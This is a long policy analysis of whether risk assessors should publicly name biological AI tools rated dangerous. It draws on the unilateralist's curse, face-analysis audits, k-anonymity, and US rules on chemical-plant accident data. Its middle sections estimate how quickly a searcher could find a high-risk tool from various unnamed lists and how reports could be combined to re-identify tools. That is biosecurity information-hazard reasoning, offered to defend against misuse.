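An assessor who withholds a tool's name this year can still publish it next year, but publishing it cannot be undone. If the tool has open weights, its developer also cannot take back the copies people have downloaded. Assessors therefore have a reason to wait when the evidence is unclear.

Waiting to publish a name is less valuable if the information soon becomes outdated. New biological tools appear quickly, and an attacker gains little from the name of one that better tools have overtaken. Righetti and colleagues gave a similar reason for publishing their case study, saying that other public models already did better at the relevant tasks. But the names that matter most are those of the best tools, which nothing has yet overtaken, and an assessor does not know in advance how long they will stay ahead. Delay also harms scientists who need the rating this year,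 and publishing it later does not undo that harm.

Irreversibility becomes a bigger problem when several assessors hold the same information and each decides alone whether to publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this. Suppose that naming Tool A would do more harm than good, and that ten assessors each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to name. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one publishes the name. In general, if *N* assessors each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

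| Chance that each assessor is wrong | 5 assessors | 10 assessors | 20 assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |

The name comes out even though nobody in this example is reckless or selfish, because the decision in effect falls to the most optimistic assessor, who is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. To bring the overall chance for ten assessors back down to 5%, each would have to cut their own chance of error to about 0.5%. Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

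The paper also gives a historical case that resembles the naming of tools. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept the public out of decisions about the Cold War. The paper makes no claim about whether publication did more harm than good.

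The figures in the table assume that the assessors' errors are independent, which is doubtful in a small field where some of the same people work on different reports and one team may follow another's example. Assessors who rely on the same evidence and reason alike will tend to be right or wrong together. If all ten always reached the same judgement, the chance that someone publishes would be 5%, the same as for a single assessor. If their errors are positively correlated, the real figure lies between 5% and 40%. The number of assessors is also uncertain. Few teams have surveyed the field as RAND and its partners did, but as agents make such surveys cheaper, more people will be able to publish one.

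Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to apply it:

- **Deliberating together.** The assessors share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. The authors point out that this may be impossible when sharing the information is the very thing in dispute. Ten teams cannot compare their lists of dangerous tools without spreading the lists.
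- **Adjusting one's own estimate.** Each assessor asks what would have to be true for their decision to be the one that counts, namely that everyone else has decided against publishing. That is evidence of having overlooked something. In one version of the model, where the true values and the errors both typically vary by about one unit, two people should act only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 units, and four people only if they estimate it at more than 1.
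- **Deferring to the group.** The assessor keeps their own opinion but follows a law, an existing institution or a majority vote, or imagines how such a vote would go. Biologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in California the next year.

Deferring to a vote requires deciding who should vote. The obvious electorate is everyone who could publish the names, but the authors note that there may be moral grounds for including everyone the decision affects. For biological tools, that would include the scientists who use them and the developers who made them, who might well vote differently from biosecurity specialists.

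Critics object that the principle discourages whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the general case for acting alone, and observes that people tend to mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues anticipated the objection, replying that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that a vote among a wider group might have supported Ellsberg. They also concede that their principle would worsen a group's existing bias against acting alone where that bias is already strong.

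If biosecurity researchers already tend to leave names out, as the index and the hackathon paper suggest, pressing them further to conform could lead them to withhold too many. The unilateralist's curse can also run in reverse. When every member of a group must agree before it acts, the most pessimistic member decides, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. By the same reasoning, if five institutions assess Tool A together and each can block publication, they will sometimes withhold a name that they ought to publish.

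*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people misread the unilateralist's curse as a flaw in collective action that affects all agents alike, when agents who account for their own fallibility suffer less from it. Bostrom and colleagues make much the same point when they describe how people can adjust their own estimates. The calculation behind the curse assumes that naming is harmful, so it cannot show that it is. But the curse does give an unsure assessor who knows that others hold the same information a reason to require stronger evidence before publishing.

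### What an assessment can do without names

The case for withholding names is stronger because some findings are just as useful without them. Companies that build general-purpose models can use RAND's result that most of the agents chose suitable tools more than 80% of the time without knowing which tools they were. Lee and colleagues kept their questions private so that they could reuse them. Righetti and colleagues' main policy recommendations are to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and to tighten control of new datasets on dangerous viruses. Neither policy depends on published names, because both would apply whichever tool an attacker had used.

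Other benefits depend on somebody, though not necessarily the public, knowing which tool is meant. An assessor can tell a developer or a government privately. Before publishing, Righetti and colleagues sent a draft to safety teams at leading AI companies, government bodies in the United States, Britain and the European Union, and several biosecurity experts. They offered to delay publication, for instance by up to 90 days, if recipients needed time to respond.

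Developers might not act on a private warning. Righetti and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological models for safety before release, but that developers have run such tests for fewer than 2.5% of releases. Many biological models need little testing, so that share is less damning than it sounds. Still, it suggests that good intentions and general warnings have not changed much, and a developer who ignored those could ignore a private letter too. Supporters of withholding can answer that a government with the names could require developers to act, if it had the legal power.

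An assessor can write privately to one developer and a handful of governments, but not to all the scientists who use Tool A if it is free to download, because nobody has a complete list of them. Those scientists are also the people best placed to notice if the rating is wrong.

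## The argument for naming systems

There are four arguments for publishing names. Scientists who suspect that a rating is wrong can challenge it only if they know which tool received it. Naming also puts pressure on developers to act, and it tells people who use or support a tool how careful they need to be with it. Finally, blaming a whole category unfairly implicates the harmless tools in it. These arguments do not all support naming the same tools. For example, pressure works best on developers who can still change the tool, while users most need a warning about tools that anyone can download.

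### Checking a score

One argument for naming systems is that it allows outside verification. Some scores are likely to be wrong, and people outside the assessing team will notice errors that the team missed, but they cannot check the score of a tool they cannot identify. Mistakes will therefore last longer if an assessor withholds the names.

The limits of the published evidence on AI and biological risk give some reason to want outside checks. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on whether language models help people find information and plan an attack, and whether biological tools help them design something harmful. They judged the studies "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in their methods and transparency.

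Peppin and colleagues compared four exercises that tested whether language models help people plan a biological attack. In RAND's exercise, 45 participants worked in groups that had either a language model and the internet or the internet alone, and the two sets of plans did not differ significantly. But the comparison lists the models RAND tested as "Not specified". Anthropic named its model, Claude 3, and reported a minor benefit to users, but Peppin and colleagues could not find the number of participants or their level of expertise.

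Because the RAND result doesn't name the models tested, readers cannot tell whether it applied to the strongest models of the time or to weaker ones, so they cannot judge how soon it went out of date. Leaving out the name therefore weakens a reassuring result as well as an alarming one. The Anthropic result shows that naming the model isn't enough, because nobody can repeat an exercise without knowing who took part.

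All four exercises concerned general-purpose models. Peppin and colleagues found no known case in which misuse of biological tools caused real harm, and little empirical work on whether the tools make a successful attack more likely. They concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk rather than an immediate one. That conclusion needs some caution, because several of the authors work for Cohere or Mistral, which build language models, and such models have improved a great deal since the paper came out in June 2025. Their complaint about transparency does not depend on this conclusion.

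Some of the secrecy is deliberate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evaluators publish sensitive results in varying detail or withhold them entirely, and that governments often classify the relevant data. The January 2025 edition said key information would probably stay private, partly because of confidentiality agreements and partly because publishing it might draw attention to promising ways to weaponize biology.

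Researchers have published more since then, though mostly about general-purpose models. The 2026 edition cites a study in which models without safeguards gave people substantial help with tasks that stand in for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. For biological tools, the Global Risk Index added a scoring method and totals, and Lee and colleagues named the two tools that their agents ran. But Aharony, writing in August 2026 in *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, still saw relatively little published work that directly measures the security-relevant capabilities of biological models. Aharony points out that catalogues list a model's size and whether its weights are available, but do not necessarily show what the model enables.

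A critic could reply that naming systems would do little to fix this, because outsiders cannot check a rating without the reasons for it, and the full reasons may be the most dangerous part of the assessment. The assessors could instead show the full assessment to a few trusted experts.

The first half of this reply is right about unpublished laboratory tests but less persuasive for the Global Risk Index, whose scoring guide is already public. RAND plans to screen tools from their technical descriptions, and a specialist who knew a tool's name could apply the scoring guide to the same description and compare results. Private reviewers would catch some errors, but the assessors choose the reviewers, and a handful of people cannot know 57 tools as well as the scientists who regularly use them. Outside researchers also lose the chance to build on the work. Manlangit and colleagues, for example,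 cannot tell how many of the 53 models on their substitute list the index had assessed.

### Pressure on developers

Naming a tool in a critical assessment gives its developer an extra reason to act. This helps only if the developer cares what readers think, can still change the tool, and responds by making it safer.

The best evidence that naming can work comes from face-analysis software. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) followed up Gender Shades, an audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. The audit tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test photographs showed members of parliament, chosen so that women and people with darker skin were much better represented than in the usual test sets.

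Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in May 2017. On 19 December the companies received the paper with the company names removed, and on 9 February 2018 the names became public in the *New York Times* and the published paper. That August, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the three products and added two that the audit had not covered, from Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the percentage-point difference in error rate between the groups each product classified worst and best.

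| Company | Named in the audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

All five products made the most errors on darker-skinned women. At the three named companies, the error rate for this group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's product still misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

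This suggests that naming caused the improvement but does not prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. Raji and Buolamwini picked Kairos because it had engaged publicly with the audit and Amazon because police were using its product, so the two were not a random sample. They also acknowledge that a company could tune its software to do well on this set of photographs.

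The dates also make it hard to separate the effect of publicity from that of the private notice. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving the paper and only two weeks after the names became public, so it had probably started work before publication. Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days. All three companies knew that publication was coming, and the study cannot show what they would have done if they had not.

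Naming also led to a useful dispute. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. They traced the difference to IBM counting only predictions with a confidence score above 99%. Customers could consider this dispute when judging the product because they knew it was IBM's.

Raji and Buolamwini think the named companies improved their products in large part because of competition, since once one company improved, the others risked losing customers. A university group that has released open weights usually has no customers to lose. It may want citations and users, and a high danger rating could bring it more of both, because the rating partly means that the tool is very capable.

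The companies also had a commercial interest in the remedy, since fewer errors made a better product. Making a biological tool safer could make it less useful, because the ability that worries an assessor may be the one that vaccine researchers want. The companies ran their software as online services, so an update could reach every customer, whereas downloaded copies of an open model stay as they are. A group that wanted to control access to its next model would have to pay to run a service, and academic hiring committees tend to give more credit for a tool that anyone can use.

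Those who favour naming can reply that the next version still matters, and that a university or funder may apply the pressure that customers do not. Aharony expects academics to resist closed models more than companies do, but also to be more open to a culture of responsibility. Irretrievable copies may also be a problem for fewer tools than people assume. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that about 23% of models have open weights. By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most biological tools as open-weight. The two may differ partly because Epoch AI's data includes large language models.

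A developer that hosts its own model can act fast. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic took several weeks to rewrite the rules for the filters that control which biology requests its Fable 5 model may answer, and to retrain the filters. But Fable 5 is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic was loosening the restrictions.

There seems to be no documented case of a developer changing a biological AI tool or restricting access to it after an outside assessor named it as dangerous. This is weak evidence about whether naming would work, because assessors have rarely tried it.

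Experience with other kinds of AI suggests that outside scrutiny often changes nothing. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, regulators, law firms and others. They found that only some audits led to results such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new rule, and they call such impact "fairly uncommon". Gender Shades is well known partly because it succeeded, so an assessor who relies on it as an example will expect too much.

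Any effect of naming may also fade. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores named AI companies out of 100 on how much information they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and to the list of companies, but companies already in the index also scored lower, with Meta losing 29 points and Mistral 37.

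Five large companies finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low position but have little reason to aim for a high one. If biological developers behave the same way, naming would move some of them off the bottom of a danger ranking but not much further. That may be enough for an assessor concerned mainly with a few very dangerous tools.

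### Knowing which tools call for care

People other than a tool's developers also make decisions about it. A hosting site can ask for identification before someone downloads the tool, or decline to host it. A journal can ask authors to justify their release plans, and a funder can attach conditions to the next grant. A laboratory that has adapted the tool for its own research can keep its version private. But they can single out a tool for extra care only if they know which tool needs it.

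*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, illustrates this dependence. It proposes several levels of access based on the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. The operators of a site that hosts hundreds of tools could not apply the scheme until somebody told them each tool's risk level. Developers could grade their own tools, but they would have the same reason as CEPI's applicants to choose a low score.

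If a risk assessment doesn't name the dangerous systems, even a careful user cannot easily work out which they are. Size is a poor guide because, as Aharony notes, larger biological models do not consistently outperform smaller ones. A lack of safeguards is also a poor guide. Epoch AI found safeguards in 95% of frontier language models but in only 1.4% of other biological models, so a user who avoided every model without them would have almost none left to use. A warning about a category can be nearly as unhelpful. Protein engineering and small biomolecule design together account for nearly half the models in Epoch AI's data, and few biologists could avoid both.

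One could object that a danger rating does not protect its readers the way a warning on a medicine does. A patient can avoid a side effect by not taking the drug. But a scientist who reads that Tool A has a Red rating is in no danger from using it, and giving it up would not take a copy away from anyone else. Most users would carry on as before, while a hostile reader would have learned something useful.

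That is a good reply for ordinary users, and it makes informed choice a better argument for telling hosts, funders and journals than for telling everyone. But ordinary users sometimes have reason to know. A laboratory that shares an adapted version of Tool A could be passing on the dangerous ability without realising it. Users can also switch to a tool with a lower risk rating that does the same job, which would give other developers a reason to compete on safety. Where no equivalent exists, however, the people who depend most on Tool A are the least likely to stop using it.

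### Blame, and what a named developer is owed

Reporting by category puts many developers under slight suspicion, whereas a mistaken public accusation concentrates the harm on one. People who favor naming on grounds of fairness argue that the harm from slight suspicion matters too, and that developers can't contest it the way they could contest a specific accusation.

A funder wary of all 57 finalists in the Global Risk Index would be needlessly wary of the 29 that needed no immediate action. In practice, funders also suspect tools that were not finalists, because nobody outside the team knows which of the 1,131 tools were. The maker of a harmless tool has no rating to show a nervous funder or to appeal.

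An assessor could clear the harmless tools by name, but this would narrow the search for the rest.

Publishing the names of dangerous tools would lift some of the suspicion from the others, but it would also produce false accusations, perhaps many. If 20 of 200 tools are dangerous, and an assessor correctly flags 18 of them but also wrongly flags nine (5%) of the 180 harmless ones, the published list would contain 27 names, a third of them wrong. If only 10 of the 200 were dangerous and the assessor caught nine, about half the names would be wrong. These error rates are invented, but the example shows that even a fairly accurate assessor can make many false accusations when dangerous tools are rare.

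For a small university group, such an error could mean lost collaborators or a refused grant, and a later correction may not reach everyone who saw the accusation. An assessor who names Tool A therefore owes its developers at least the following:

- notice before publication, including the finding, the evidence for it and the exact version of the tool that the assessor examined
- a fair period in which to respond, with a publication date set in advance so that they cannot block the report by staying silent
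- their reply, or a fair summary of it, published next to the rating
- a clear statement of what the rating means (a Red rating, for example, does not mean that anyone has misused the tool or that its developers were careless)
- a quick way to have a mistake corrected and a new version assessed again

The first two have precedents. The Gender Shades auditors sent the companies a private copy of the findings a little over seven weeks before naming them publicly. Before publishing scores in the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the researchers sent them to the companies for rebuttal.

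These protections have drawbacks. In the 2025 edition of the index, the companies that engaged most with the researchers over their disclosures scored considerably higher. Some of that may reflect real openness, but a right of reply also favours developers with staff to spare for it. A university group might need more time than a large company, and help understanding a scoring method designed by biosecurity specialists. Giving notice can also put the assessor at risk. Birhane and colleagues point out that outside auditors usually have no special legal protection and can face retaliation from companies, and a hostile developer could use the notice period to prepare a legal threat.

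Fairness remains the weakest of the four arguments for naming, and it bears more on how to name a tool than on whether to name it. Nine developers listed by mistake could easily lose more in total than 180 developers lose from a vague suspicion of their field. Supporters of naming can answer that a public mistake can be seen and corrected. But that depends on the assessor having offered the protections above, and it doesn't help a developer whose tool is hard to assess and whose rating stays in dispute.

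### What private notice cannot do

A strong reply to all four arguments is that the assessor should keep names out of the public report and tell the developer, and perhaps a government, in private. A developer whose system has been wrongly rated is better off learning of the rating privately than from the press, but private disclosure does not help the makers of harmless tools in the same category.

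Private notice can also create pressure. It probably had some effect in Gender Shades, but the companies knew that their names would soon be public. A letter is easier to ignore when no publication will follow, unless it also goes to a funder or to a government that can compel an answer. Some legal duties apply only to an identified system.

Withholding the names from the public limits verification but doesn't prevent it. Developers know their own tools well and can correct factual errors, though they also have an interest in a lower score. Independent experts who agree to keep the names secret could check both the developers and the assessors. Everyone else would have to trust the result, which is the situation Peppin and colleagues complained about.

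Public naming supports informed choice in a way that private notice cannot. An assessor could write to the largest hosting sites and funders, but journals rely on outside referees, so hundreds of people would soon know the names. For open tools, the only way to warn everyone who might download them is to publish the warning. However, these are also the tools whose names stay useful to an attacker for longest.

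## How well a category conceals the systems in it

Both sides of the argument assume that a report hides the tools by leaving out their names. How well it hides them depends on what else the report says and what its readers can look up. Privacy researchers use the term "re-identification" for working out whom an unnamed record describes, and readers can do the same with an unnamed tool.

In the standard example, from Massachusetts in the 1990s, the agency that bought health insurance for state employees gave researchers medical data on about 135,000 employees and relatives, believing that the data were anonymous. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, then paid twenty dollars for the voter list for Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Both files gave each person's birth date, sex and postal code, and the voter list also gave names. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date. Three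 of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his postal code. Anyone with both files could therefore find the governor's diagnoses and prescriptions.

Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, proposed a test for how well a data release conceals the people in it. The data holder first identifies the details that outsiders could find elsewhere, such as birth dates. The release is k-anonymous if each combination of those details in it occurs at least *k* times. With *k* = 5, each person shares the same combination with at least four others. Similarly, when a result is published without naming the AI tool, the tool could be any system that fits everything said about it. Those systems make up its anonymity set, and outsiders can use public catalogues of AI tools to identify them.

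### What each detail gives away

Suppose that an assessor describes Tool A, one of twenty protein-design tools, without naming it. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the report says | Tools that still fit |
|---|---|
| It is one of the twenty protein-design tools | 20 |
| It comes from a university | 12 |
| It is free to download | 7 |
| Its developers released it in the past year | 3 |
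| They work in a particular country | 1 |

A rare detail narrows down the possible systems more than a common one. In a database of 1,196 biological AI models, Epoch AI found that about 58% offer open code for running them, while only 3.8% are available solely through an API, a connection to software on the developer's servers. A reader who learns that an unnamed model has open code can therefore rule out about four in ten candidates, compared with 96% if the model is available only through an API. Several common details together can also identify a system. If each one halves the number of remaining candidates, ten will narrow the 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index survey to about one, and six will do the same for its 57 finalists.

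A table that breaks down ratings by both category and country can identify individual tools. The index has eight categories, and its finalists come from 24 countries. A table of categories by countries would have 192 cells for 57 tools, so at least 135 cells would be empty and many of the others would probably contain a single tool. A Red rating in a single-tool cell would identify the tool if the country had produced no other tool of that kind. By contrast, one Red rating in a category of thirty tools would leave thirty candidates.

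Assessors can make details less precise. In Sweeney's examples, the data holder replaces full birth dates with years and drops the last digit of the postal code. An assessor could give a continent instead of a country. Leaving small numbers out of a table also helps, though readers can sometimes recover them by subtraction. If a report counts thirteen Red tools in total and the visible rows add up to twelve, the hidden row contains one.

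Even a large anonymity set doesn't protect its members if they all share the sensitive property. One of Sweeney's illustrative tables contains two women with the same race, birth year and shortened postal code, which is enough for *k* = 2. But both have hypertension, so a neighbour who knows that one of them is in the data learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers. Similarly, a report that gave the highest rating to "all six tools of this type" would reveal each tool's rating, because anyone could look up which six they are.

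A category with a high proportion of dangerous systems can be nearly as revealing. Thirteen of the 1,131 tools in the survey, about 1%, have a Red rating, compared with 23% of the finalists. Even without ratings, a list of the finalists would therefore identify tools about twenty times as likely to have a Red rating as a tool picked at random from the survey. This is a reason to withhold the whole list of finalists, not just the thirteen names.

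Assessors can also undo one another's precautions. Sweeney mentions that the US Departments of Defense and Energy declassified ageing information about joint projects in different ways, so readers could reconstruct the original from the two partial releases. Readers could likewise identify biological tools by combining two reports on them, one broken down by country and the other by release date, even if each report was safe alone. Sweeney proposes basing every later release on the earlier one, so that no detail becomes more specific than it already was. RAND could follow that rule in its continuously updated observatory, but it doesn't control what other assessors publish.

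### How long a search would take

Sweeney's test was designed to protect particular people. Finding a dangerous tool is easier than finding the governor's medical records, because any of several tools may serve the purpose. A better measure of what a category conceals is how many tools a searcher would expect to check before finding a Red one.

Suppose someone checks a list of *N* tools, including the thirteen Red ones, in random order. The Red tools divide the other *N* − 13 into fourteen runs, counting the one before the first Red tool and the one after the last. Each run has the same expected length, (*N* − 13)/14. The searcher finds the first Red tool right after the first run, so the expected number of checks is (*N* − 13)/14 + 1, or (*N* + 1)/14.

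The table applies this formula to the totals that Zakaria reports. It also shows the expected number of checks needed to find one particular Red tool, (*N* + 1)/2, and to find all thirteen, 13(*N* + 1)/14.

| List to search | To find any Red tool | To find one particular Red tool | To find all thirteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,131 tools | 81 | 566 | 1,051 |
| The 367 shortlisted tools | 26 | 184 | 342 |
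| The 57 finalists | 4 | 29 | 54 |

If each check took half an hour, 81 checks would take about 40 hours, and four would take two hours. Someone with the list of finalists would have a better than even chance of finding a Red tool within three checks. An attacker who needed one specific ability would have to search longer, since perhaps only one or two of the thirteen would have it.

Withholding the names also makes more work for defenders than for attackers. A regulator trying to contact the developers of all thirteen tools would have to check almost the whole list, thirteen times as many tools as an attacker who needs only one of them would. The regulator can avoid this search only if the assessor shares the names privately.

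These figures assume that no tool outside the thirteen deserves a Red rating. The team scored only the finalists, so there may well be others. Another thirteen among the unscored tools would cut the expected number of checks in a search through all 1,131 from 81 to 42.

The calculation also assumes that the searcher has a list of tools and can recognise a Red one on sight, and both assumptions make the search look easier than it is. The index published no list, so the searcher would have to compile one or start from somebody else's catalogue. A novice might also not be able to tell from a tool's technical paper whether its abilities were dangerous.

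The assumption of random order, by contrast, overstates the number of checks, because an expert would not search at random. A protein designer knows which tools colleagues admire and which ones nobody uses, and would start with the most capable tools for the task. If this knowledge narrowed the survey to 100 tools, including ten of the thirteen Red ones, the expected number of checks would be 101/11, or about nine.

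AI could also reduce the work each check takes. Epoch AI used language models to filter roughly 34,000 search results and to extract details of more than a thousand models from the papers describing them. RAND plans to use a language model for the first screening of new tools in its observatory. Neither system conclusively determines how dangerous a tool is, but a rough sorting would be enough to improve on a random search.

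A category therefore conceals its members best from people who cannot judge a tool for themselves, and hardly at all from specialists.

### Publishing the names and hiding the safeguards

Unlike the Global Risk Index, Epoch AI names the models in its 2026 database, which covers 1,196 released since September 2024. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio commissioned the database. Readers can see each model's release date, training data and accessibility, but Epoch AI has redacted the information about safeguards. Researchers and others with "a legitimate interest" can ask for it by email.

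The accompanying report gives totals for the redacted information. Only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards, and without the frontier language models the share falls to 1.4%.

The published percentages fit together if the 1.4% figure covers every model in the database except the frontier language models, or about 17 of 1,174. The figure is easy to misread as a share of the "notable" models, because the report gives it while discussing them. These are 72 models that Epoch AI singled out for reasons such as highly cited papers or well-known developers. If the frontier language models all count as notable, only about 50 of the 72 are other models, and 1.4% of 50 is less than one model. Among those 50, the share with safeguards is probably about 8%, or four models.

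From the totals alone, a reader could guess that any given biological model has no documented safeguards and be right more than 98% of the time, so the blank fields conceal very little about a typical model. They conceal more about the 17 or so models with documented safeguards, because they hide which method each one relies on. According to the report, developers applied safety techniques after training to 65% of these models and left dangerous sequences out of the training data for 35%.

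The redacted facts are not secret, since Epoch AI collected them from published papers. The full table would not show which models are safe, because Epoch AI did not test whether the safeguards work.

A smaller public collection presents similar information without redactions. It contains between ten and twenty examples of biosecurity statements and practices from developers of biological tools and other AI models, and was last updated in July 2025. It names each tool, quotes its developer, and records steps such as consulting experts or testing for misuse. The collection is meant to give other developers wording and practices to borrow, which blank fields would not provide.

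The two projects can reasonably treat the same kind of fact differently, because its sensitivity depends more on how complete the list is than on any single entry. The developers in the smaller collection chose to publicise their precautions, and a few such examples are little help to someone looking for tools without any. Epoch AI's full table would let a reader sort more than a thousand models by whether they had safeguards.

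Epoch AI and the Global Risk Index both conceal the link between a tool's name and its hazards. This works only if readers cannot match the names in one publication with the facts about danger in another. Epoch AI adapted its categories from the index's, so the two publications sort tools in similar ways, and either organisation would need to consider what the other has published before adding detail to its own tables.

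### The compromise on chemical plants

The American government faced a similar problem in 1999. The Clean Air Act requires industrial plants that handle large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to file risk management plans with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Each plan includes an estimate of how far a chemical would spread in a worst-case accident and how many people live within that distance. The EPA intended to put the plans online because it expected an informed public to push plants to become safer. The FBI and others objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for the most damaging target.

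In August 1999, Congress exempted the accident scenarios from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year and ordered two assessments. One examined how much posting the scenarios online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and the other examined how disclosure would encourage safety. Both found an effect. In *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), the rule that settled the matter, the Department of Justice and EPA accepted that the information would help someone choose a target and that publishing it would probably prevent many accidents.

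The evidence for the safety benefit came partly from an earlier programme that published factories' toxic emissions. Plants the press had labelled the worst polluters cut their emissions significantly more than others. Critics replied that economic incentives and other regulations explained most of the reductions, and the worst polluters also had the most to cut. But the EPA found the same pattern among plants with fairly low emissions that had received bad press. This supports the argument that naming puts pressure on developers, at least those who can still change their tools.

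There was less evidence on terrorism. Nobody had carried out a successful attack of this kind in the United States, although the police had foiled two plots. The agencies admitted that they lacked the data to estimate how many deaths each policy would prevent or cause. They restricted the information anyway, reasoning that one successful attack could do more damage than many accidents, and that the added risk would begin at once while the safety benefits would take time.

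The rule gives people several limited kinds of access:

- Anyone can visit one of at least 50 federal reading rooms, show photo identification, and read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country. Visitors may take notes but not copies.
- People can also read the scenarios for plants in or near the area where they live or work, without counting them towards the ten.
- An indicator service tells people whether an address they enter might lie within the danger zone of at least one plant. It does not name the plant, but explains how to find out more.
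- The public website includes some of the less sensitive details, such as the safety systems that a plant took into account. It leaves out others, including the chemical, the quantity and the number of people at risk.

The monthly limit works by making a full search slow. The programme covered more than 15,000 plants, so one person reading about ten a month would need at least 125 years to cover them all. The limit doesn't stop someone interested in a particular plant. Of the counties that had any of these plants, 82% had ten or fewer, few enough for one person to read about in a month.

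The agencies also considered one commenter's "mosaic" concern that individually harmless facts can become dangerous when someone combines them. This was part of the reason for keeping the names of the chemicals off the website, despite the public benefit of knowing them.

Officials may discuss an individual plant's results with its neighbours, but they may not publish a statewide or national ranking of identified plants based on the restricted scenarios. That ban is the closest parallel to withholding the thirteen Red names. The concern, as with Epoch AI's table, is about a list that readers can sort more than about any one fact. The limits were still in force in August 2026, according to the online text of the regulations, eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000).

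Totals from the restricted data do reach the public. In *RMP Facilities in the United States as of December 2019*, a Congressional Research Service memo for a House committee, Gottron and Shea (2020) counted plants by state and by the number of people a worst-case accident could affect. That number was a million or more at 83 plants. One state had 35 of them, and five states had one each. A count of one does not identify the plant, but someone who knows the state's industry may be able to guess which it is.

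The compromise still has critics, including EDGI (2026), a group that monitors federal environmental data. In a May comment, it pointed out that the government's assessment of the terrorist threat was more than 25 years old and that both terrorism and the web had changed greatly since. It added that accidental releases are more frequent than deliberate ones, and that communities can prepare better if they know where the plants are and what could go wrong. Assessors of biological tools could also end up relying on an outdated threat assessment if they withhold names because of today's threat and never revisit the decision.

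The indicator service would be difficult to copy for biological tools. A chemical leak threatens the people nearby, so an address is a good guide to who needs a warning, and the service can warn them without identifying the plant. The risk from a biological tool isn't tied to a place, so the nearest equivalent would let a scientist enter a tool's name and learn its rating. This would reveal which named tools are hazardous, one tool at a time. A limit of ten queries a month would slow down a hostile user who had to search all 1,131 tools at random, since finding a Red one would take about eight months on average. But someone who had the list of 57 finalists would probably find one in the first month.

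## Giving the names to some people and not others

Under tiered disclosure, an assessor gives more detail to the readers who need it. The American limits on chemical-plant data, by contrast, treat every member of the public alike. RAND plans to reserve its observatory's detailed assessments for trusted governments, and Epoch AI considers email requests for access to its redacted fields. For Tool A, the public might read that three of twenty protein-design tools received the highest rating, while the developers, a regulator and the largest hosting sites learn which three. The assessor then has to decide who belongs in each group and what to do if the people told privately ignore the warning.

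### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) divides the contents of a biological safety evaluation among three groups of readers. The scheme reflects the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member firms, which build general-purpose models.

| Tier | Who receives the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
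| Public | Everyone | The research question, the models tested, the participants' expertise, an outline of the methods, the main findings and the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and intermediaries | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, and ways of getting more out of a model |
| Private | The developer and others responsible for safeguards, sometimes including government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model, its training data and private datasets |

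The public tier covers which models the evaluators tested and how much expertise the participants had, two things that Peppin and colleagues found missing from earlier exercises. But if the results are alarming, the Forum lets evaluators restrict several items, including the names of the models. It wants information to circulate more widely only when there is high confidence that this will not create an information or attention hazard.

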